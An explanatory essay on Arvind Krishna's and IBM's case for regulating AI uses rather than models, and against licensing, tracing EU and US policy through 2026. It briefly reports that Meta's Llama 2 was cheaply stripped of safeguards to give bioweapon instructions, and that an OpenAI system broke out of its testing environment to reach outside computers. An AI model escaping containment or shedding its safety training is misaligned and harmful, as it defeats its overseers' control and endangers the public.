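# Arvind Krishna's "precision regulation" of AI and his opposition to licensing models

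## Regulating uses of AI instead of the technology

Arvind Krishna, the chairman and chief executive of IBM, argues that governments should regulate risky uses of artificial intelligence, hold the companies that build and use it legally accountable, and let developers build models without a licence. IBM calls this approach precision regulation, in which rules apply to particular uses of AI and are stricter for riskier uses. The company adopted the idea shortly before Krishna took charge, and other IBM officials worked out most of the detail.

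Krishna studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur and earned a doctorate in the same field at the University of Illinois. He joined IBM's research division in 1990 and later ran it. He was a main architect of IBM's 2019 purchase of Red Hat, an open-source software company, and succeeded Ginni Rometty as chief executive of IBM in April 2020.

IBM sells software, consulting and computing hardware, mostly to businesses and governments, and does not run a mass-market chatbot. Krishna described its AI business in a May 2024 interview with Yahoo Finance, which Jacobino wrote up in *Why IBM's CEO says don't regulate AI technology*. IBM's clients can run its models where they like and adapt them with their own data, without giving that data to IBM. Krishna's main examples were call centres, repairing ageing software and "digital labour" that takes over routine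 office tasks.

In the debate over AI regulation, a developer builds an AI model or system and a deployer puts it to use, such as a bank that buys a model to sort loan applications. A general-purpose model, or foundation model, can serve many uses that its developer did not choose. IBM's *What policymakers need to know about foundation models* compares this to learning to cook, which lets a person make almost any dish. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

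### IBM's 2020 proposal

In January 2020 IBM published *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper by Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, who ran the company's policy group from Washington and Brussels. Rometty was still chief executive and about to lead a panel on AI at Davos. Brody and Carville (2020), in *The next frontier in tech policy*, reported that IBM hoped for rules stricter than industry would write alone and looser than governments might impose alone. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, explained to them that if companies refused all rules, or simply waited, governments would eventually react to a scandal with more prescriptive rules.

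Hagemann and Leclerc start from three pillars. A company's accountability should match the risk of the application and the company's own part in it. People should be able to learn where an AI system operates, how it works on them and why it reached a result. Companies should test for bias and security before deployment, and again during use where appropriate. Five duties follow, for developers ("providers" in the paper) and deployers ("owners"):

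- appoint a lead AI ethics official who answers for risk assessments and internal rules;
- assess each system's potential for harm, briefly at first and then in depth for the riskier ones, with records that an auditor can check;
- disclose what a system is for, without having to reveal source code;
- explain decisions that matter to individuals, which means keeping an audit trail of input and training data;
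- test for bias, robustness and security, both before sale and after release.

The strictness of these duties depends on an initial risk assessment with three factors: the potential for harm in the intended use, the degree of automation, and whether the user substantially relies on the system. If a program suggests interview questions to a recruiter, the recruiter can ignore them, and a bad suggestion does little harm. A program that rejects applicants before anyone reads their files ranks high on all three factors, even if it runs on the same model.

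Much of the proposal is standard-setting with industry's participation, so it is less strict than a list of its duties suggests. Hagemann and Leclerc write that good testing can come from agreed definitions and global standards, without new AI-specific legal requirements. They would also reward companies that certify to such standards with some protection from liability.

### The argument for regulating uses

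Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued for precision regulation before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), she compared AI to a wrench. A worker can use a wrench to assemble a desk or an aeroplane, and the rules for desks and aeroplanes do not depend on the wrench. She asked Congress to define high-risk uses clearly, require impact assessments for them, and guarantee that people know when they are dealing with a machine. She wrote that making an exception for generative AI and regulating it apart from its applications would be "a serious error".

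She also rejected some technology leaders' call that spring for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, arguing that people already had these systems under control. Montgomery and Rossi add in *How to keep AI development moving without compromising safety and security* that broad rules on the technology would leave lawmakers constantly chasing new developments.

One of Montgomery's requests departs from the principle of regulating uses instead of the technology. She wanted the law to make developers disclose how they built a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on, regardless of how anyone later uses it. IBM's position in 2023 was thus to accept transparency rules for the technology itself but oppose stopping or restricting its development.

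Krishna's own contribution, in the May 2024 interview, was partly historical. He asked his interviewers to imagine a government in 1995 setting out to regulate the internet by regulating dial-up modems. He then made a practical point about digital technology: regulate it, and "it will go offshore". With that added, the argument runs:

1. AI does harm when somebody puts it to a use.
2. The same model serves harmless and harmful uses, so a rule on the model burdens both.
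3. Rules on a technology date quickly or drive the work abroad.
4. Rules should therefore attach to uses.

Nobody disputes that one general-purpose model serves many uses. The warning that work will move abroad is weaker, because a government can apply a rule to any model sold in its market, wherever it was trained. A developer that moved its laboratory abroad would still have to follow the rule unless it stopped selling there. The argument for regulating uses depends mostly on the claim that harm begins with use, which holds much better in some cases than in others.

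### Chatbots, credit and deepfakes

Montgomery's example is an easy case for regulating uses. A chatbot that recommends restaurants can do little harm, while a system that helps decide who gets credit can keep a family from buying a house. The harm depends on the decision, and the lender is easy to identify and can test its results for discrimination. A rule on the underlying model would add little to regulation of the lender and would also apply to the restaurant chatbot.

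Precision regulation still requires someone to list the risky uses of AI, and once a government adopts it, companies will lobby over what goes on the list. When the European Commission proposed to treat AI in employment as high-risk, for example, IBM (2021) objected that the category covered every human-resources application, regardless of its actual danger. The objection is fair for a scheduling tool.

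Deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic images, video or audio, are a harder test of the idea of regulating uses instead of the technology. In *IBM's AI Ethics Governance Approach to Deepfakes*, published in April 2024, Montgomery urged governments to prohibit distributing materially deceptive election deepfakes. For the United States, she backed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bipartisan bill against using AI to depict federal candidates falsely in political advertisements to sway an election. IBM also signed an industry accord on deceptive AI in the 2024 elections. In December 2023, it had welcomed the Senate's draft of the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness.

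These bills are a clear example of precision regulation because they punish a particular deception without restricting image generators. They work if a court can reach the deceiver. A court can reach a campaign's advertising agency, but it may be unable to reach an anonymous user abroad who runs an open-weight model on a home computer. In that case, there is also no company deploying the model that could be held responsible instead.

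According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the EU now prohibits AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, including "nudification" apps, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. This is still a rule about a use, but it applies to the supplier of the tool as well as the person who posts the picture. IBM's framework can accommodate such a rule when the tool has one obvious purpose, but a general image model that produces the same images on request is harder to fit into it.

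### Facial recognition

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis, Krishna wrote to five members of Congress about racial justice. The blog post *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reprints the letter. Krishna announced that IBM no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software. He opposed using such technology from any vendor for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and called for a national dialogue on whether police should use it at all. He also wrote that vendors and users share a responsibility to test police AI for bias and have the results audited.

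Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called the withdrawal the boldest such move yet by a big technology firm. But it was limited from the start, as ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* relays a report that IBM would continue to support existing clients.

Krishna's letter to Congress is hard to reconcile with the wrench analogy. He withdrew IBM's facial recognition software instead of continuing to sell it and refusing bad customers. He called the software "general purpose", which seems to imply that a tool with any number of uses is itself a risk because its maker cannot control them. A company's decision about its own products is not a law, and Krishna did not ask Congress to ban the technology. But he did act on the technology itself when he judged its uses too hard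 to police.

IBM stayed in biometrics, and within about two months news emerged of its £7 million contract with the UK Home Office. According to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*, IBM would supply an interface for searching police databases, including the Police National Database's biometric matching.

A larger contract followed on 28 June 2023. The Home Office (2023) award notice describes a matching platform in five stages, beginning with fingerprints. Stage three adds a face-matching algorithm for immigration, stage four adds passport and settlement records, and stage five adds facial matching for law enforcement. The contract runs for five years, with an option for three more. The notice listed its value as £65.7 million, which was later corrected to £54.7 million, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition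 contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear*.

Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* contrasted the contract with Krishna's letter. Campaigners at Black Lives Matter UK and Amnesty International called the contract a betrayal of the 2020 commitments. Imtiaz Mufti, an IBM spokesman, replied that IBM still did not sell general-purpose facial recognition. He said the platform helps police and immigration staff identify suspects against stored records and cannot take in video, which scanning a crowd would normally require. By then, Krishna's letter was no longer on IBM's website, and TechSpot traced its removal to early 2022.

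Mufti's reply is consistent with the wording of the letter, because a bespoke system for named agencies is not a general-purpose product and a search against stored photographs is not live surveillance of a street. The reply is harder to reconcile with IBM's position three months later. In September 2020, Wilding reports, the company singled out "one-to-many" matching, which compares one face with a whole database, as the kind of facial recognition most prone to mass surveillance and racial profiling. The Home Office platform does one-to-many matching. According to the notice, the platform also holds passport photographs, most of them of people not suspected of any crime, although the notice does not state that police may search them.

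The dispute shows that a use-based rule can bind anyone only if someone other than the seller defines the forbidden use. EU law provides such a definition. It bans live remote biometric identification by police in public places, with narrow exceptions, and classes other remote biometric identification as high-risk. A system like the Home Office's would probably be legal in the EU, under strict conditions.

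### General-purpose models and the EU AI Act

A wrench cannot do anything by itself, but a newly trained model may already be able to break into computer networks or coach a novice through making a pathogen before any deployer has chosen a use for it. Anyone who steals the parameters or downloads an open-weight release gets the full ability. A duty on deployers does not help at this point, because the people likely to misuse the model will not file impact assessments. Only the developer can look for the ability in time and decide whether to release the model and how to guard it.

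IBM's published answer lacks detail. In IBM's explainer on foundation models, Montgomery and two colleagues grant that such models can pose new risks, but conclude that policy should focus on deployers and that officials should study emerging risks carefully. Krishna came closer to addressing the problem in May 2024, when he said that those who develop models should be accountable for "what the models can do". This duty concerns a model's abilities rather than its uses, and it differs from a safety check before release mainly in timing, since such accountability usually comes after the harm.

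The EU's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, regulates both uses of AI and the technology itself. It divides uses into four levels of risk. It bans practices such as social scoring and puts strict requirements on high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and software that sorts job applications. It requires transparency for systems such as chatbots and leaves most other AI alone. These rules on uses are close to what Hagemann and Leclerc proposed.

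The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which sorts them by capability. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every developer must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also designate other models. This is not a licensing regime in the ordinary sense, because developers must notify the Commission but don't need to wait for its permission.

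The threshold gives some support to Krishna's position. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation at six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of one). A model with 8 billion parameters would need about 200 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more than developers normally use at that size. Yet Krishna said in the same 2024 interview that an 8-billion-parameter model could now do the work of one with 200 billion. If smaller models keep becoming more capable, a fixed threshold will miss some dangerous ones and become outdated, as he predicted.

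Rules based on use also become outdated. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI almost entirely by use. Because large language models did not fit that scheme, the Council and the European Parliament had to add a chapter on general-purpose models before the draft became law.

In its 2021 submission on the EU's draft AI Act, IBM praised the draft for regulating specific uses and "not the AI technology itself". It supported the bans on certain uses and the duty to tell people when they are talking to a machine. It asked the EU to expressly exclude general-purpose tools and to state that suppliers of pre-trained models are not providers under the law. Responsibility would then fall on whoever turned the model into a high-risk system. IBM also objected to letting regulators demand source code and to a requirement that data be "free of errors", which it called impossible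 to meet.

IBM lost the argument over general-purpose models but still supported the EU's AI Act. When the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, IBM (2024) welcomed it, predicting that it would build trust while "promoting innovation and competitiveness". IBM's *What is the Artificial Intelligence Act of the European Union* lists the company's own Granite among the models covered by the new chapter on general-purpose AI.

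IBM was also among the first 26 signatories of the July 2025 code of practice (Kroet, 2025), a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply with that chapter. The code covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that the safety part concerns only models with systemic risk. Signing the code may therefore place little burden on a company that favours small models.

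The timetable has slipped, partly because the European standards bodies twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that high-risk systems are to follow. In June 2026 the Parliament adopted a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

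| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement starts |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans added in 2026, including "nudification" apps |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

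The rules are taking effect in an odd order for IBM. The duties on models, which IBM tried to keep out of the law, already apply, but the requirements for high-risk uses, which come closest to precision regulation, are at least a year away.

### Krishna's complaint about Europe

In her April 2024 article, Montgomery described the AI Act as a law "which IBM has long supported". In an interview in New Delhi on 16 November 2026, Krishna said that Europe is the only place that regulates so hard "that innovation becomes hard", and that over-regulation there had left "no ecosystem at all", according to IANS's *India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage* (2026). He credited the Indian government with holding back but warned it against bailouts and picking winners. IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026) reports that Sandip Patel, the head of IBM India,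 had similarly praised the country's "very smart approach" a month earlier. India's guidelines start from broad principles and a review of existing laws for gaps, which suits IBM's preference for targeted additions.

The two statements are partly compatible. IBM supported the Act's risk-based design but objected to particular burdens from 2021 onwards. By September 2024, IBM was asking the EU, in *Open, Collaborative, Competitive* (2024), to make the Act work in practice and to stop adding rules. In the remarks IANS reported, Krishna named no particular law, and Europe has many others that affect data and software. A company can support the structure of one statute and still think there is too much regulation overall. Some independent critics take a similar view of the Act itself. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that its requirements for high-risk systems are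 too demanding and that the 2026 amendments only delayed the problem.

In 2024 IBM predicted that the EU AI Act would promote innovation, but in 2026 IBM's chief executive said European regulation had smothered it. He may have changed his mind, but the Act offers weak evidence for doing so, because its most demanding rules on uses of AI have not yet taken effect. His claim that Europe has "no ecosystem at all" is also wrong, since the European developers Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs signed the same code of practice as IBM.

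## The case against licensing AI models

A licensing regime requires developers to get the government's permission before they build or release an AI model. Krishna has argued against licensing since 2023, when Microsoft, the head of OpenAI and two senators from opposite parties all supported some form of it.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known licensing proposal on 16 May 2023, at the Senate hearing where Montgomery testified for IBM. He suggested a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. The standards would cover dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, and independent auditors would check compliance. Altman said the rules should not hold back small companies or open-source projects.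 Montgomery disagreed about the agency and told the senators to build on existing regulators.

Nine days later Microsoft published a policy blueprint that called for licensing highly capable foundation models and the large data centres that run them. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a framework that included an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and developers of AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to test models before deployment and report incidents.

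Altman has since changed his mind. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. At the same hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke mostly about electricity, skills and exports. Blumenthal and Hawley have stayed closest to the original idea. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme and ban them from deploying a system unless they did.

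### Krishna's three tenets

Krishna made his case at the first AI Insight Forum on 13 September 2023, a meeting that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held to educate senators about AI. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates also attended, along with union leaders and civil-rights advocates. The press could not attend, so the public record consists mainly of prepared statements and what participants said afterwards. Schumer said everyone in the room raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. Participants could agree on that and still disagree about licensing, as Krishna and Altman did.

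An article that Krishna published that autumn sets out the three tenets he took to the forum. Inquirer Business' *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* (2023) is the international version, dated 10 October. In a version for American readers, Krishna addresses Congress and the administration directly. The tenets are the same in both:

1. Regulate the risk of AI, and not algorithms. This is IBM's precision regulation.
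2. Make those who create and deploy AI accountable, with no immunity from liability.
3. Support open AI innovation, and do not create a licensing regime.

Krishna defends the third tenet in only a few sentences. He argues that a licensing regime would raise costs, hinder innovation, put smaller companies and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and strengthen the market power of a few firms. It would also risk regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to control. He says an open ecosystem would be good for competition, skills and security.

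Later in the article, Krishna writes that IBM does not release technology to the public "without fully understanding its consequences". A licence for powerful models would require other developers to show something similar. His objection must therefore be to government judging in advance whether developers meet that standard, rather than to the standard itself.

### Costs, capture and openness

Licensing would certainly raise costs, because developers would have to pay for tests and paperwork. That expense looks modest beside the cost of building a frontier model. Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so a $5 million licence application would add at most 5%. Delay is the more serious problem, because a developer might wait months for a decision, and a model can lose much of its commercial value in that time. A statutory deadline for the regulator would limit the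 delay, but an understaffed regulator might then approve models it had not properly examined.

Krishna is also right that a fixed cost burdens small firms most. The usual solution is to exempt developers below a threshold, as Altman's proposal did. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill described in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), does the same. It does not create a licence, but it shows how a law can single out large developers. Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, says it ties coverage to substantial spending on AI research and development, so that it covers only a handful of companies. A start-up would have nothing to file. Precision regulation also has fixed costs, which a ten-person firm that sells hiring software would have to bear.

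Krishna could reply that limiting licensing to models above a threshold does not fully protect open-source developers. Most of them adapt models that a large company has released rather than train large models from scratch. If a regulator stopped Meta from publishing a model's parameters, thousands of small developers would lose access to that model too.

The warning about capture dates back at least to 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. It was reasonable to be suspicious when the market leader and its largest investor asked Congress for licences. In an example from aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Congress then tightened supervision of manufacturers but kept certification. Capture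 is also a danger for the rules Krishna prefers, since companies can lobby over the list of high-risk uses and help write the standards. Altman's reversal weakens the theory that licensing was a plan to shut out competitors, because OpenAI was still a leader in 2025 and would still have benefited.

Krishna's remaining claim, that open development is safer, draws on experience with open-source software. When anyone can read the code, more people find and fix its flaws. IBM's *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), a submission to the US government that Montgomery signed, applies this reasoning to open-weight models. It cites research on "self-destructing" models, which are meant to resist being adapted for harmful purposes, and notes that the researchers needed access to a model's parameters.

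The comparison with software fails once a model has a dangerous ability. When someone finds a security hole in an open-source program, its maintainers publish a fix and users install it. The developer of an open-weight model that can help make a weapon can also publish a safer version, but people who want to misuse the model will keep the old one. They can also remove its safety training cheaply. At Schumer's forum, according to the Washington Post, the technology critic Tristan Harris said his organisation had spent $800 to make Meta's Llama 2 give instructions for a biological weapon. Zuckerberg answered that such information was already on the internet.

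In its submission, IBM sides with Zuckerberg. It cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that the models of the time gave people planning a biological attack no significant advantage over an internet search. It also quotes a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, to argue against restricting open weights. But the agency said the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and it recommended monitoring the risks so that the government could act if that changed. The RAND result also soon became outdated. Within five months of IBM's submission, Anthropic and OpenAI had both added stronger safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

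Krishna therefore makes a good case against licensing AI developers in general. His points about cost and small firms are much weaker against a licence confined to a few frontier companies, and his claim that openness brings safety is weakest there, because those companies' models are the most likely to be dangerous. But such a licence would still risk regulatory capture and hurt everyone who builds on open models.

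### The chip precedent

Krishna's article cites semiconductors as a precedent. He writes that "we have never licensed the invention of new chips" and that government regulates when, where and how people use them.

The first half is true. An American company needs no permit to design a processor. The second half leaves out the most important chip rules of the decade. Since October 2022 the United States has required export licences for advanced AI chips bound for China, and the test for whether a chip needs one is mainly technical. A later version of the rule, published a week after Krishna's article appeared in the Philippines, multiplies the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A score of 4,800 or more puts a chip under control. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives

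312 × 16 = 4,992.

The A100 is therefore just over the threshold, whether the buyer wants it for weapons research or for recommending videos. Other parts of the rules depend on use, such as the controls on chips for supercomputers in China. American chip policy thus combines capability thresholds with controls on use, which makes it closer to the EU's AI Act than to precision regulation.

Export licensing for chips is also a poor precedent for open-weight models. A chip maker can sell at home while it waits for an export licence, but a developer that posts a model's parameters online releases them in every country at once. If governments treated models as they treat chips, open release of a powerful model would be the first thing to need permission.

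IBM has seen this risk. In its 2025 submission, it asks Washington to apply export controls to hardware but not to model weights or software. It suggests limiting how many AI chips a target country may run in parallel in one data centre or region. This is a sensible way to restrict computing power, but it regulates the technology regardless of how anyone uses it.

Other precedents favour licensing. Regulators approve medicines before anyone may sell them, and they certify an airliner's design before it carries passengers. Montgomery's own wrench analogy used the aeroplane as an example of a regulated use, but an airliner's maker needs approval of the design itself, long before an airline decides where to fly it. A general-purpose model has many uses, as a wrench does, but as much can go wrong with it as with an airliner.

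### The Biden order and the AI Alliance

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, less than two months after the forum. Under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, the order required developers to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe how they protected the model's parameters and share the results of safety tests. The threshold was ten times the one the EU later adopted, and high enough that it did not affect open-weight developers at the time. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the limit.

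IBM welcomed the order, and Krishna does not appear to have objected in public to the reporting duty. His tenets did not require him to object, because a duty to report, like the EU's duty to notify, is not a licence. However, the duty depends on a model's size rather than its use, so a strict reading of his first tenet would rule it out.

On 5 December 2023 IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group of more than 50 companies, universities and research bodies that supports open AI development. The founding members included Intel, AMD, Hugging Face, CERN and NASA, but not OpenAI, Microsoft, Google or Anthropic. The members planned to build open models, develop shared safety tests, support a wider range of AI chips, and make the case for openness to policymakers. The Alliance organised support for Krishna's third tenet, and its work on safety tests partly answered the charge that open developers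 ignore risk. But the tests cannot prevent a careless release, because nobody is obliged to run them. Meta has also become more cautious. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it chose to open source as AI approached superintelligence.

### From Biden to Trump

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and then invited proposals for an AI action plan. IBM's submission, dated 28 February, praises a "permissive regulatory regime". IBM repeats the principle of regulating uses, asks for a federal law that overrides state laws on AI, and opposes mandatory third-party audits. It accepts that new approaches to foundation models "may be warranted at some point" but argues that the consequences of imprecise regulation are too great to try them now.

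IBM also proposed weaker rules for AI uses in the submission than it had before. In 2023, Montgomery asked Congress to require impact assessments for high-risk AI. In the 2025 submission, which she signed, IBM recommended voluntary ones. Precision regulation had always meant accepting strict rules for risky uses in exchange for freedom to develop models, but IBM was now asking for that freedom with less strict rules on uses.

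In an October 2025 Axios interview, *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*, Krishna said he was sorry that the Senate had defeated Republican senator Ted Cruz's attempt to impose a moratorium on state AI laws. Asked which rules the federal government should adopt, he named none, and said that existing laws on mail fraud and consumer protection could catch anyone who deliberately misused AI. This argument does not cover a developer that releases a dangerous model by mistake, though it may be right about fraudsters.

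By the following spring the government was examining models for national security risks, and Krishna no longer objected to such reviews in themselves, only to how long they might take. In Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground* of 5 May 2026, he said that regulators of banking, health care and telecoms already supervised the use of AI in their industries. He said a judgement from officials "within a few days or a few weeks" would serve everybody well, but a "bloated bureaucracy" would make it harder for the United States to win the AI race.

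### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but backed out hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), describes the version he signed on 2 June as scaled back. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two versions nearly identical.

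The part on frontier models is short. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives several agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
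3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access partly so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Developers' participation is entirely voluntary. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop, publish, release or distribute a model. A separate section directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This regulates how AI is used, an approach IBM has always favoured.

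In *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order*, Krishna (2026) applauded the order the same day, mostly for its attention to cybersecurity and open-source software. He went further the next day in an interview at a conference in New York, calling the approach "the right one" (Axios, *IBM CEO backs Trump's narrowed AI executive order*, 2026). According to a CEOInterviews transcript, *Arvind Krishna on AI regulation*, he wanted light guardrails that let the government "come and intercede" when it has "some evidence that something may be too dangerous".

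In CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI executive order*, Krishna also calls the process "not quite voluntary", because it is hard to refuse a president and the government could stop buying from a company that did not cooperate.

Both remarks go beyond the text. The section on frontier models does not let officials stop a release, whatever evidence they have, and it sets no penalty in federal purchasing. If Krishna is right that the government would use purchasing as a threat, companies that sell to it would face a nearly mandatory review, without the deadlines, published criteria or right of appeal that a licensing law could include. A classified threshold makes this worse for a small developer, which may not know whether its model is covered until it asks. Someone worried about regulatory capture ought to dislike these features, but Krishna did not mention them.

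Krishna still opposes licensing, but he has moved away from his position that regulation should target uses of AI and leave the technology alone. He opposed a requirement for permission in 2023, and the order he praised explicitly rejects one. He also wrote in 2023 that regulation must account for the context in which AI is deployed. Under the order, however, a model becomes "covered" because of what it can do on the NSA's benchmark, which doesn't take context into account, before any customer has used it. A bank's chatbot would be covered if it ran on a model that was good enough at hacking.

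The change had precedents. In May 2024 Krishna said that developers should answer for what their models can do, and IBM's 2025 submission allowed for new approaches to foundation models. He may also see a voluntary review as something other than regulation, though that is hard to reconcile with his saying it has teeth. The best reading is that he now accepts government scrutiny of a model's dangerous abilities before release, provided it is quick and does not end in a formal permit. He has not explained how this fits the first tenet.

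### The bills of 2026

Congress began to consider stronger powers that summer, after an OpenAI system broke out of its testing environment and reached outside computers. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* on a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require the largest developers to publish risk frameworks, report incidents and undergo independent audits, under a single national standard. The provisions its sponsors announced do not include a power to shut down or restrict models.

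Negotiations in the Senate went further. According to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, were discussing a duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States would be unable to enforce their own laws on some of these risks. Reuters (2026) also reported, in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions. No text had been published by mid-September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that the main dispute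 was over who would run the safety tests.

Licensing keeps a model unreleased until the government approves it, whereas a power to block lets the developer release it unless the government objects, so a slow or understaffed agency doesn't delay releases. The difference is smaller for open-weight models, because a block is useless after release, so officials would need to see the model beforehand and have time to test it. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants mandatory testing at the national laboratories for the most powerful models. Combined with a power to block, that would come close to the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023.

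The threshold for blocking a model matters as much as the power to block it. A confidential draft bill by Anthropic, which the press obtained in October, would allow a block only if a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). By then the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that without a bipartisan agreement any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

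Neither Krishna nor IBM appears to have taken a public position on any of these bills. IBM's earlier statements suggest it would support parts of them and oppose others. The company wants federal law to override state AI laws, as both the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft would do to some extent, but it has opposed mandatory outside audits, which the FRONTIER Act would require. It is harder to predict whether IBM would support a power to block models. Krishna said in June that government should be able to intercede when it has evidence of danger, and the Senate draft would give it the legal means to do so, subject to court review.

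## Legal liability, voluntary commitments and IBM's commercial interest

Under Krishna's approach, developers would need no permission to release a model, but they would be liable in court for harm they cause, which would give them a reason to be careful. In the second of his 2023 tenets, he asks governments to make those who create and deploy AI "accountable, not immune to liability".

### Who would answer for what

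Krishna wants legislation to hold developers and deployers accountable in the context where each works. Under such legislation, for example, a company that uses AI to make employment decisions could not claim immunity from discrimination charges, and a developer who creates a financial algorithm that promotes fraud would be liable for the harm.

Both cases are easy because employment law already binds an employer whatever tools it uses, and an algorithm that promotes fraud has an obvious fault. It is harder to say who should pay when a scammer uses a general-purpose model to write convincing letters to pensioners. The developer did not choose that use but could have foreseen it, and Krishna does not say how much a developer must do to prevent foreseeable misuse.

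Krishna cites Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act as a warning. Under this 1996 US law, a website is not legally the publisher of what its users post, so the victim of a defamatory Facebook post can sue its author but not Facebook. Courts have read the law broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an appeals court held that it protected AOL even though the victim of a hoax had told the company about the posts. Section 230 probably does not cover chatbots, because it applies to content that somebody else provides and a chatbot generates its own. Krishna is concerned that Congress might create "another broad shield against legal liability, irrespective of reasonable care".

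The reference to reasonable care suggests that he means negligence, under which a company can defend itself by showing it was careful. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm its product causes even if it was careful. BSA (2025), a software trade group that IBM belongs to, calls strict liability a poor fit for AI because outcomes depend heavily on how a tool is deployed.

Politico's *IBM CEO* reports that Krishna repeated the argument in an October 2023 interview. He said two thousand years of economic history had shown that people become more accountable when they are liable for what they create. Under his proposal, developers would be liable for flaws in their systems and deployers for improper use. He admitted that this probably didn't make him popular with everybody, and he did not explain how lawmakers should enforce it.

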